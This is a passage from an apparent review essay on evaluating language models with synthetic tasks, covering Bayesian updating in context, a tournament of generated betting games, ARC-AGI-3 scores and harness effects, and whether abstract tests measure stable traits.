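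Passing this check doesn't prove that a model samples, however. GPT-4o always ended at 100% heads, wherever it started, because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could only get stuck at the other end. Cui and Yu recognise that this result comes from the procedure and not from a belief about coins. The imaginary model that adds nine and a half years would pass too. All six models passed on lifespans, and Cui and Yu conclude that they were sampling, but a model that gave one fixed prediction for each age could have produced similar results.

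A simpler check is to ask the same question many times and measure the spread of the answers. If a model answers "78" nearly every time it is asked about a 40-year-old, its answers can't be samples from any reasonable posterior. A model that does sample may still update incorrectly. If the player with the risky option gave evidence half its proper weight, its chain would settle at 8.5% instead of 10%, a small error and much smaller than the error from a player that doesn't sample. We couldn't tell from choices alone whether the player underweighted the evidence or had a firmer prior.

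### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

Iterated learning works only if a model's use of the examples in its prompt resembles Bayes' rule. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) tested this with GPT-3.5 on medical prediction problems. They told the model to behave like a linear formula, which multiplies each feature of a patient by a weight and adds the results. They fitted weights to its predictions, first with no examples in the prompt and then with 25. The first set of weights estimates the prior that the model uses in context, and the second estimates its posterior. They could then compare the estimated posterior with the one that Bayes' rule gives for that prior and those examples.

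GPT-3.5 followed a linear formula reliably on only two of the five datasets in this test. Its posterior agreed well with Bayes' rule on one of these, about diabetes, but not on the other, about heart disease. Two usable cases from an old model are weak evidence about current models, but they are a reason not to assume Bayesian updating. Gupta and colleagues' more favourable findings came from coin flips, a much simpler task.

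Capstick and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 directly for its best guess at each weight and how uncertain it was. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (maximum difference), these stated priors differed by 0.15 to 0.39 from the priors GPT-3.5 used when making predictions. The priors it used were mostly centred near zero, as if it had little information about the disease. The stated priors, however, improved predictions when Capstick and colleagues built them into an ordinary statistical model. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5 had the relevant information but failed to apply it in its own predictions. A model's stated prior can therefore reflect what it has learned better than it reflects the prior behind its answers.

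Experimenters can check these methods on generated problems by supplying a prior and seeing whether the method recovers it. They could tell the model that 80% of blicket machines follow an OR rule and that all sets of blickets are equally likely. They would then give it the result of one random test with one or two objects and ask it to guess the rule and which objects are blickets. A program would generate each new result from the model's previous guess. If the model adopts the stated prior and samples from its posterior, 80% of its guesses will eventually be OR rules. A model that always names a hypothesis with the highest posterior probability will choose OR every time, because one such test never makes an AND hypothesis the most likely.

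## Freshly generated games

In a hidden-rule task, the machine works the same way whoever is using it. In a game, the payoff also depends on an opponent, so a player needs expectations about what the opponent will do. Famous games are a poor way to study those expectations because models may have learned how to play them from published work. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered small models from three companies in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found a distinct style for each company. Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's kept cooperating even where they did disastrously as a result, and Claude was the most forgiving. But the prompt contained the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and textbooks also give advice on how to play. Payne and Alloui-Cros randomized the length of each match to make recall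 less useful, but a model could still have learned its general approach from that literature.

Generating the game from a seed removes much of this problem, since a model can't recall a solution and has only general strategic knowledge to rely on. However, a developer could still train a model on thousands of other games from the same generator. That model would have learned what the generator tends to produce, even though it had never seen the test game.

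### Building and filtering the games

GENSTRAT, the generator that Shadarevian and colleagues built, assembles each betting game from modules. It first draws the phases of the game and the branches between them, then fills in details such as the deck, hand sizes, betting order, and any auctions, simultaneous moves or peeks at the opponent's cards. Each module includes a description of its rules, and the generator joins these descriptions into the rulebook that the models read.

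The game from seed 4643, for example, has eight cards: the 10, jack, queen and king of two suits. Each player starts with ten chips and three cards and pays three chips into the pot. Between the two betting rounds, a player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% risk of having to pay a chip. The highest total wins, but each king loses 3 points, which lowers its value from 13 to that of a 10. A model that valued kings as in ordinary poker would overrate any hand containing one.

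Random combinations of rules often make bad games. The generator therefore plays each draw 2,000 times with random moves and rejects it if any of these is true:

- The game takes more than ten moves per player on average.
- One seat wins more than 65% of the deals that have a winner.
- More than 40% of the conditions in the rules are almost always or almost never met.
- More than 20% of the phases occur in fewer than 5% of deals.
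- Some branch of the rules can never apply.

Only 2,000 of 12,351 seeds passed. Shadarevian and colleagues then picked 50 games by repeatedly adding the one least like those already chosen. This gives a wide variety, but it also gives unusual games more weight in the results than they would have in a random sample from the generator.

The ground truth is only useful if the rulebook matches the program that runs the game. In 34 of the 50 games the two differed slightly, mostly because the text omitted a detail, such as whether an auction winner swaps a random card. Rerunning the games with corrected text and code changed no model's rank by more than one place. To catch such errors automatically, Shadarevian and colleagues had a language model rebuild each game from the rulebook alone and compared the two versions. When they planted 68 rule changes that affected play, this check caught 66.

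### Five measures of complexity

To describe the games without using any language model's results, the researchers had simple programmed players play them and calculated five measures.

| Measure | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| State space | How many different situations a player can face |
| Temporal contingency | How much the comparison between actions depends on unseen cards and later play |
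| Opponent dependence | How much that comparison depends on who the opponent is |
| Information | How much a player gains by planning around its own cards |
| Precision | How much a small departure from the best action costs |

Temporal contingency mattered most. Suppose a player can bet or check, and two futures are equally likely. If betting earns 4 in the first future and 2 in the second, while checking earns 2 and 0, betting is better by 2 in both, so temporal contingency is 0. If betting instead earns 4 and 0 while checking earns 1 and 3, the better action depends on the future. This dependence accounts for 90% of the variation in payoffs, so temporal contingency is 0.9.

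A game can get a high score without requiring planning, despite what the name suggests. Shadarevian and colleagues point out that a game with a single move, betting on a coin the player can't see, gets the maximum score of 1.

### The tournament

Nine models played in April and May 2026, and three more joined in September. Each match was a single deal. The models had no memory of earlier deals and did not know who they were playing. Each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats, so that neither benefited from better cards. The results cover 40,412 matches, excluding failed ones. The table gives each model's strength in chips per game relative to the average of the twelve.

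| Model | All 50 games | Eight hardest games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | +1.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +1.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | +0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +1.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | +1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −1.07 |
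| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −1.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −4.05 |

The order within the top six is uncertain, particularly for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which joined in September and met only three to five opponents each. The gap between the best and worst models is 1.7 times as large on the hardest games as on all 50. Part of that increase comes from higher stakes, since the ratio fell to 1.35 when the researchers scaled each game by how much its payoffs vary under random play.

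Familiarity with poker doesn't seem to explain the ranking. The strongest models' lead was no larger on games that resemble Kuhn and Leduc poker, two small versions that researchers have studied for decades. If anything, it was larger on less similar games, though this difference disappeared after adjusting for the five measures. The ranking also predicts results on new games of other kinds, which suggests a more general skill.

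### A habit and its price

Strength ratings only compare models with one another, so Shadarevian and colleagues set an absolute standard by computing the *equilibrium* of 27 of the games, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can beat an equilibrium player on average over both seats.

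Ten models played a total of 1,080 matches against the equilibrium. The five frontier models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. The researchers also calculated the regret of 66,306 tournament decisions, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the deal. GPT-6 Astra had zero regret in 99.1% of its decisions. For the frontier models as a group, this share fell from 98% on the easiest third of the games to 93% on the hardest, and for the weakest models it fell from 89% to 69%. Most of the hardest games were too large to solve, so the 93% and 69% figures come from only two games.

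A player can break even against an equilibrium strategy without playing one. Suppose two players each put 1 chip in the pot, and the first gets a high or a low card with equal probability. With a high card, the first player always bets another chip. With a low card, they can give up the pot or bluff by betting. The second player can fold or call, and a call wins only against a low card. At equilibrium, the first player bluffs with a third of their low cards and the second calls two-thirds of the bets. The table gives the first player's average winnings.

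| First player bluffs with | Against an equilibrium opponent | Against an opponent who knows this strategy |
|---|---|---|
| No low cards | 0.33 | 0 |
| A third of low cards | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| All low cards | 0.33 | 0 |

A player who never bluffs has zero regret against the equilibrium. But an opponent who notices can fold to every bet, which costs the non-bluffer a third of a chip per deal. Equilibrium play is unpredictable, so an opponent can't exploit it this way.

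Shadarevian and colleagues tested whether models randomise by giving them the same prompt ten times at decisions where the equilibrium requires randomising. The strongest models nearly always gave the same answer, usually the one with the higher equilibrium probability. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer at only 9% of these decisions. If all other moves followed the equilibrium, an opponent who exploited this pattern would gain about 0.02 chips per deal against GPT-6 Astra, 0.06 on average against the top models and 0.13 against the weakest.

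This is probably the clearest case of researchers measuring a habit separately from skill. They measured skill by regret against the equilibrium, which the habit doesn't affect, and measured the habit by how many chips an opponent could gain by exploiting it. That gain is small, which also explains why the habit barely affects the models' results.

There are some exceptions. GPT-5.4's answers were close enough to the equilibrium proportions that the test couldn't distinguish the two. Requests to some of Google's models used a fixed random seed, so those models would have repeated their answers anyway.

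Not randomising can also be reasonable. An ideal observer never needs to randomise, because for any fixed belief about the opponent, at least one action is best, and a player who always takes it loses nothing by being predictable. The models had little reason to randomise in a single deal against a stranger. A stricter test would state in the prompt that the opponent has read the model's strategy and will exploit it. If the model still gave the same answer every time, that choice could no longer be justified by a belief that the opponent couldn't predict it.

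Solved games can reveal other preferences between equally good actions. When GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose different actions in a solved game, both actions were optimal 83% of the time. In those cases, the models differed in style, which scores don't measure.

### Beliefs about the opponent

One small game, seed 4968, shows how much a prior about the opponent can matter. It has three cards (a jack, a queen and a king), and the rules publicly reveal who holds the queen. If the other player bets, the player with the queen must decide whether the bet is a bluff with the jack. At equilibrium, a player with the king always bets and one with the jack bluffs with probability 9/13. The bettor therefore holds the jack 41% of the time, and at that rate calling and folding are equally good for the player with the queen.

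GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both derived this equilibrium in their written reasoning. But in the tournament, players who bet almost always held the king, so GPT-5.4 was right to fold the queen. DeepSeek V3.1 put the chance of a bluff at 50%, above the 41% threshold, and called every time. Its calls were consistent with that estimate, but the estimate was too high for these opponents. GPT-6 Astra, the top model overall, bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B, which always called, and lost six chips with each bluff. Its strength on this game was therefore −0.95, although that figure is based on few opponents.

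Shadarevian and colleagues conclude that the models differed in this game mainly in their priors about the opponent, and that whether such a prior is a failure depends on who is playing. An ideal observer for this game needs a prior over opponents as well as over cards, but the generator supplies only the prior over cards.

The experimenter can remove this uncertainty by choosing the opponent and disclosing its strategy. In another experiment, three models wrote complete strategies as programs, and other models played against these programs with or without a description of the program's strategy in the prompt. Disclosure raised the average result by 0.72 chips per game. On five solved games, the researchers could also score each response on a scale from 0, the worst possible response to the program, to 1, the best.

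| Player | Strategy hidden | Strategy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 come from sampling error. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 exploited a known strategy almost perfectly, so their earlier shortfall came from not knowing the opponent. Some of that shortfall was unavoidable, because even an ideal observer couldn't have known the program in advance. Llama did no better when shown the strategy, which suggests that it optimizes poorly, though its scores are very uncertain.

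### Games that remove or reverse familiar cues

The penalty on kings in seed 4643 reverses a familiar cue by accident. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, removed and reversed such cues on purpose, to measure the expectations people bring to a new game. They built a simple platform game and altered it in steps. Some versions replaced recognisable pictures with plain blocks or made dangerous things look attractive. Others hid which parts of the screen were objects, or changed how ladders and gravity worked. People needed about two minutes to finish the original game and more than twenty to finish the hardest version. General expectations, such as that objects matter and that things which look alike behave alike, were especially important. The extra time each version took is an estimate of how much people relied on the cue it removed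 or reversed.

A learning program can also pick up a cue that its designers never intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent got its reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still played competently, avoiding obstacles and enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end because it had learned the wrong goal.

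The levels in CoinRun were freshly generated, so the agent hadn't memorised them. The problem was that the generator always put the coin at the end of the training levels, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. Putting the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels reduced the problem. No generated test can reveal a reliance on some feature unless the generator varies that feature.

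*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar error in Gopher, a language model. The prompt gave examples of addition and subtraction problems that always had two unknown values, which the model had to ask for before answering. Given a problem with no unknown values, such as 6 + 2, Gopher still asked a question like "What's 6?" Both systems are old, but much stronger models showed the same pattern in 2026 when they played a new set of unfamiliar games.

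### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 games, 25 of them public, which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of up to 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including undo and clicking on a cell. The player gets no instructions about the controls, rules or goal.

The designers assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic understanding that people develop early in life:

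- Objects persist, move and collide.
- Shapes can be symmetrical, rotated, connected, or inside one another.
- Things fall, bounce and keep moving.
- Some objects act as if they have goals.

The games contain no words, numbers, recognisable pictures or cultural conventions, such as green for "go". People made them by hand, so the foundation can't generate new ones by changing a random seed. Instead it keeps 110 of them private and requires each one to differ from the rest. Two games are too similar if a single program can solve both and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

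This precaution came from the foundation's experience with its earlier puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on them, the model's reasoning matched numbers to the correct colours, although the prompt never gave the code. The model had evidently learned the format in training. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that developers may have trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, which would be like practising on other draws from the same generator.

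The score measures efficiency. If people need $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the level's score is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 1. Thinking and calculation are free, and only actions in the game count. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, and unfinished levels score 0. A model that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%. One that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck gets 6/15, or 40%. A single score can therefore hide very different kinds of play.

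The human standard is also higher than the average tester's performance, because the baseline $h$ for each level comes only from people who completed that level. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

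When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no frontier model scored above 0.5%. By November, several had essentially solved it, as ARC Prize's *Results* shows.

| Model | Listed in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 72.44% |
| Grok 4.7 | September | 10.05% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | October | 5.81% |
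| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 2.82% |

### Missing priors, weak exploration or lost memory

The evidence since launch supports the explanation that the models had too many priors and too little memory. The launch scores alone suggested a simpler explanation, either that models lacked core knowledge or that they had it but explored badly.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from two models that scored under 1%. The models repeatedly mistook the new games for old ones, including Tetris, Breakout and CoinRun, and wasted actions testing rules from those games. Their priors about video games were strong, but too specific and wrong. They often noticed what an action did without working out what it was for. Opus 4.7, for instance, saw that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but never combined the two to reproduce the target picture.

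Early success could reinforce a mistake. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough to finish anyway. The second level required pushing objects into matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. As in CoinRun, the first level had rewarded the right and wrong rules equally.

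Much of the shortfall came from the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. According to OpenAI, the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising long histories raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in explaining away a low score, but ARC Prize found the same effect in its own tests of a later model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored at most 62.7% with the standard harness, which keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write, and up to 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning. With the second harness and its highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96%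 of levels.

GPT-6 Astra had the same weights in both harnesses, so it started each game with the same priors. Missing core knowledge therefore can't explain its lower score with the standard harness. Poor exploration strategy needn't explain it either, since a player that forgets what it has learned has to explore again. ARC Prize's results page doesn't list the harness used for its scores, but its September entry for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the result with the harness that preserves reasoning. So some of the gap between models in the table above could come from how well each company's system manages memory.

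Another possible obstacle is perception. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several formats. The model used 200 to 300 actions and failed when it received the grid as raw numbers. It needed 12 to 24 actions with an image, and 6 when it also had a description of the layout and could run code. People needed about 10. Each format had only one trial, so the exact counts are weak evidence, but the difference between raw numbers and images is large.

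*ARC-AGI-3* argues against this explanation because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game when researchers added a harness from Duke University, without changing the format of the grid. But the harness let the model run Python on its past observations, which could also have solved a perception problem. On another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with and without the harness.

A player with accurate perception and sensible priors still needs to explore. Banwait also wrote a program that identifies the objects in a picture and guesses their roles, such as which one the player controls. On 23 new games, it reconstructed the grid perfectly, but its guesses about roles were right only 6% to 50% of the time. In such games, a good player should use an action or two to test its first impression.

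*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes its theory of the game as a program, checks it against past observations and plans with it. With GPT-5.5, the agent finished 15 of the 25 public games but failed almost completely on some others, possibly because it settled too early on a wrong theory. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested which parts of such an agent matter. Switching to a stronger model often helped more than requiring the agent to write, simplify or verify a program. GPT-5.6 Sol finished every public level with just a written description of the game as its theory, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. However, OpenAI released this model after the games became public, so its training data may have included them.

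For models that still score under 10%, we can't tell from the score alone which of these explanations applies. An experimenter could add one kind of help at a time: first a preserved memory, then a list of the objects on the screen, then the record of a good explorer, and finally the full rules. The first addition that produced a large improvement would indicate the main obstacle. Core knowledge needs a different test, closer to the one Dubey and colleagues gave people. If the game were changed so that things fall sideways or objects pass through one another, a model that relies on core knowledge should need more actions than in the original, while a model without it should do about as well in both versions.

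## Whether abstract tests measure what they claim to

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the harness as well as on the model. A synthetic test can miss its target in other ways too, and it helps to keep three questions apart:

- Does the test resemble the situations that the experimenter wants to draw conclusions about?
- Does it measure one stable trait, which appears again on another day, in another wording and in another task?
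- Does the model treat the test as it would treat a real task?

Whether a test gives stable results is a separate question from whether it measures what it claims to. A game on an NK landscape could measure a stable habit that has nothing to do with business strategy, and a model's answer to a realistic business case could change each time someone rewords the case.

### Sampling situations as well as subjects

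Resemblance to the target is usually called *ecological validity*, but the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who coined the term, used it more narrowly for the correlation between a cue that an organism can perceive and the thing the cue indicates (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020, *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*). Brunswik's meaning suits experiments with named options. In the three-armed bandit, the labels "Highest" and "Lowest" had a perfect positive correlation with the payoffs in one version and a perfect negative correlation in the other. Nobody knows how strongly the word "differentiation" correlates with success among real companies, so we can't say which version is more like business.

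Brunswik's method for getting results that generalise was *representative design*. The experimenter specifies the situations the results should apply to, then samples tasks from them, much as a pollster samples voters. *Keep it real* describes his complaint that psychologists had a "double standard", because they sampled people carefully but picked tasks by hand.

A generator samples tasks from a population that the experimenter invented. Suppose waiting for a later reward is the better choice in half of a generator's worlds, and the evidence in each world points to the better choice 75% of the time. A model that follows the evidence is right in 75% of worlds, and a model that always waits is right in 50%. If waiting is better in 80% of real cases and the evidence is equally reliable there, the first model is still right 75% of the time, but the second is right 80%. The balanced test correctly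 shows that the second model ignores the evidence, but wrongly suggests that this makes it less accurate in real cases.

Holleman and colleagues think researchers should specify the context they care about instead of asking for more ecological validity in general. That seems right for language models too. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks, asks of each task whether "a person really use[s] a model in this way". The alien game fails this test, since people don't ask models how to sell art to aliens. It could still be a good model of a company trying out combinations of activities, depending on its structure.

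### Abstract problems have associations too

Economists have argued about a similar problem since they began using simple games to measure generosity and trust. *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007) lists five influences on behaviour, besides money, that often differ between the laboratory and ordinary life: moral considerations, scrutiny, the context of the decision, who chooses to take part, and the size of the stakes.

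One of their examples follows the same group of sports-card dealers across settings. In the laboratory, dealers who received higher offers supplied better cards, which looks like a taste for fairness. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers didn't know they were in an experiment. There, price was barely related to quality unless a buyer could check the quality and might come back.

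Their discussion of context applies even more directly to language models. Henrich and colleagues ran nearly identical games in 15 small-scale societies and found large differences in how people played. The Orma of Kenya recognised a game about contributing to a common pot as a *harambee*, the collection they hold when a community builds a school or road, and gave generously. Although the researchers had removed the content from the game, the players supplied their own. People may also play a one-off game as if they will meet the other player again, in which case an experimenter can think they are being kind when they are protecting their reputation.

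The main objection to abstract tests of language models is that removing the content from a problem doesn't remove the model's priors, because the bare problem has associations of its own. Models with no information about a function fell back on textbook search methods, and Opus 4.7 mistook new games for Tetris and Breakout. A test on an NK landscape may therefore measure what a model learned from optimization textbooks and puzzle collections. The leaning towards the long term in business advice may exist only when words like "investment" are present, in which case no abstract test will find it, however good the generator is.

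A defender of abstract tests can reply that they measure general habits of search, such as settling too early, repeating past choices or ignoring rewards. Levitt and List themselves accept that an artificial setting can be right for a clean test of a general theory. A failure in an anonymous bandit task is enough to refute the claim that a model always follows the evidence.

I think the reply is correct, but it narrows what the test is about. Suppose a model waits for the later reward in 52% of balanced anonymous worlds, and in 85% of the same worlds when the options are called "long-term investment" and "quick return". The second figure is 35 points above an even split. A general habit would account for about 2 of those points, and the wording for the other 33. The anonymous test alone would have found almost no leaning. It also wouldn't measure three things that made up most of the problem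 in the strategy study: which details the model notices in a long case description, what it assumes a company wants, and what it believes about an industry.

### Whether people have a general tendency to explore

The reply assumes that general search habits exist. Researchers have tested this directly in people, with discouraging results. In *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024) gave 678 people five tasks and four questionnaires about exploration. Two of the tasks were the alien game and a bandit. In the other three, people decided how many boxes to open before stopping, how often to sample options before a final choice, and when to observe an outcome instead of betting on it. If one tendency underlies all this behaviour, people who explore a lot in one task should explore a lot in the rest.

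Measures from different tasks mostly didn't correlate. The only significant correlations were 0.17 and 0.23, both between the size of people's steps in the alien game and measures from the bandit. At a correlation of 0.23, one measure accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. For most of the remaining pairs, Anvari and colleagues could rule out a correlation as high as 0.2. The questionnaires correlated fairly well with one another but only weakly with behaviour in the tasks.

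People were more consistent within a task. When 254 of them came back after a month, the correlations between their two results ranged from 0.44 to 0.69 for the behavioural measures, with the alien game the most stable. These figures also show that the measures are noisy, and noise hides real agreement. The standard correction is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

where $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between two measures and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are their correlations with themselves on retest. It raises 0.17 and 0.23 to about 0.3 and 0.4. So the alien game and the bandit probably do share something, but most of what each one measures is specific to it.

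*Foraging, exploration, or search?* also reports a lack of agreement among a foraging task, a bandit and a task about choosing a job candidate in 261 people. In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, Witte, Thalmann and Schulz estimated people's exploration strategies from bandits and found poor to moderate reliability and minimal correlations between tasks. But they argue that simpler computational models improve both the reliability and the correlations, so part of the disagreement comes from the analysis. Behavioural measures of risk-taking are also considerably less stable over time than questionnaires, according to *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*.

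Low correlations don't prove that people search badly or at random. Someone may reasonably expect good slot machines to be common and good pictures for aliens to be rare, and so explore little in the first game and a lot in the second. Correlations also reflect only differences between people, so they could be zero even if everybody explored too much in every task.

Sample size also matters in studies of language models, many of which compare ten models or fewer. Anvari and colleagues point out that two tasks had a correlation of −0.33 in an earlier study with 56 people and +0.44 in their own pilot with 38. Both correlations were statistically significant, and at least one must be badly wrong.

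### How stable language models are

The largest study of stability in models, *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), uses ordinary work instead of games. It analysed 27,803 task records from 80 models running in 50 harnesses and computed 318 features of each record, such as how often the agent planned or which kinds of word it used. Of these features, 179 were reproducible for the same model on the same kind of task, 118 of those also held across kinds of task, and 79 of the 118 also distinguished one model from another.

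So models have stable traits, but more often in how they write than in what they do. By my calculation, 45% of the features of an agent's writing passed all three filters, compared with 15% of the features of its actions. The filters were also lenient, since a feature could pass with an average correlation of 0.3 between tasks and with 90% of its remaining variation between runs of the same model.

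Zhao and colleagues subtracted the estimated average effect of each harness (the agent software a model runs in) before looking for traits, so their study can't show that a model behaves the same way in different harnesses. This makes sense when the aim is to describe the model, but an experimenter who tests in one harness and draws conclusions about another needs to know how large the effect was. ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a harness's effect can be very large.

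The third filter would also discard any habit that every model has. The seven models in the strategy study shared most of their leanings, so those leanings wouldn't count as traits in this sense, although they may matter most to users. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also found similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks in all twenty of its models, which had to perform the tasks they chose. Tests with known payoffs can show whether a shared preference is a mistake, which comparing models with one another can't do. That is a good reason to keep using these tests despite their artificiality.

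A model's leanings can persist across different subjects. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models three tasks: steering a drone, prioritising patients and investing money. Each model rated the risk of a situation before choosing what to do, so the researchers could compare how boldly models acted at the same perceived risk. Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with drones and the most cautious with patients and money. When the models were ranked by how sharply they responded to rising risk, the order was not consistent across tasks.

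This is some evidence that a leaning is not confined to one subject, although it depends on excluding Grok 4. Including it lowers the rank correlation between the drone task and each of the others from 1 to 0.33. All three tasks also had meaningful content. An anonymous fourth version, with the same information and choices, would show whether the order stays the same without that content.

### Wording, format and the order of options

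A leaning that changes with the wording of the question is hard to call a prior. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) tested this with a survey that economists use to value cleaner rivers. Six models advised a household on whether to vote for an improvement in water quality that would cost it a given amount in tax each year for five years. There is no right answer, but support should fall as the tax rises, and a larger improvement should be worth at least as much as a smaller one contained within it.

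Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes every time in the first round, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. But when asked for the most that a richer household, earning $100,000, should pay, it gave median answers between $575 and $1,650. Letting Haiku reason before giving a figure multiplied its answers by 2.8, and GPT-4o's by 2.3. Experimenters who each used only one of these formats would have drawn confident but quite different conclusions about how much Haiku values clean water.

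The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, did much better. Their support fell to 0% and 8% at $3,000, and they passed every test of economic theory that Alexander and Kling could score. But only the four older models had answered the open-ended question, so it is unclear whether the newer ones are stable across formats. The prompt also always listed "No" before "Yes". Bandit experiments have shown that models can form a stable preference based on option order, so a model may look consistent only because the order never changed.

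A generator can easily randomize the wording, format and option order along with the payoffs. The experimenter can then report how much of the variation in a model's choices comes from each. If rewording changes the choices as much as changing the payoffs does, the test hasn't measured a leaning about payoffs.

### What models report and what they do

Zhao and colleagues compared the behavioural traits they inferred from hundreds of games with models' answers to a standard personality questionnaire, which would take much less work to collect. Among the pairs that should match, such as planning and conscientiousness, the highest correlation in the expected direction was 0.12. For people, such correlations are around 0.30.

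Broad questions may be the problem. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) instead asked 11 models about the particular behaviour they were about to test, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. They varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt, and measured how each model's answers correlated with its behaviour. When the questions and the task were in one conversation, the correlation was 0.22 for risk-taking, 0.47 for agreeing with others under pressure and 0.67 for honesty about confidence. For implicit bias it was −0.59, meaning that models tended to produce more stereotypes in runs where they reported a stronger intention to avoid them.

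Kocielnik and colleagues then put the questions and the task in separate conversations. The link between the two largely disappeared for agreeing under pressure, but survived for honesty and implicit bias. Much of the original link apparently came from the questionnaire remaining in the prompt, because a model that has just evaluated a policy tends to adopt it. Asking a model for its prior as well as watching its choices, as suggested earlier, can therefore change those choices. It is safer to ask one copy of the model for its prior and have another copy, which hasn't seen the question, play the game.

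### NK landscapes as a model of strategy

Strategy scholars use NK landscapes because managers often must choose a combination of activities without knowing how the activities affect one another. Albert and Billinger list studies that have used the model to examine imitation between competitors, industry profitability and organizational design. Its advantage is that the experimenter can change how strongly choices interact while holding everything else constant. Work with the model can also contradict its users' assumptions. Simulations usually assumed that managers change one thing at a time, with an occasional long jump, until experiments showed that people search more broadly.

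An NK landscape, however, leaves out a great deal of strategy. A manager can work out in advance why a low price goes with a standard product and a large factory, but two choices in an NK landscape fit together because a random number happened to be high. There is no causal story to reason from, so a model gets no benefit from understanding why activities support each other. Felin's objection that strategic value comes from departing from past opinion also has no counterpart there, because nobody can have a theory about a table of random numbers.

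Vuculescu and colleagues criticise the structure of the landscapes as well. They argue that real problems often consist of parts within parts, a hierarchy that K can't express. Hierarchical problems tend to be deceptive, meaning that most improvements lead away from the best solution. In many real systems, a change may also have no effect, whereas two strings on a standard NK landscape practically never have the same score. A searcher can cross a flat region by accepting changes that neither help nor hurt, but a standard landscape doesn't test whether a model would do so.

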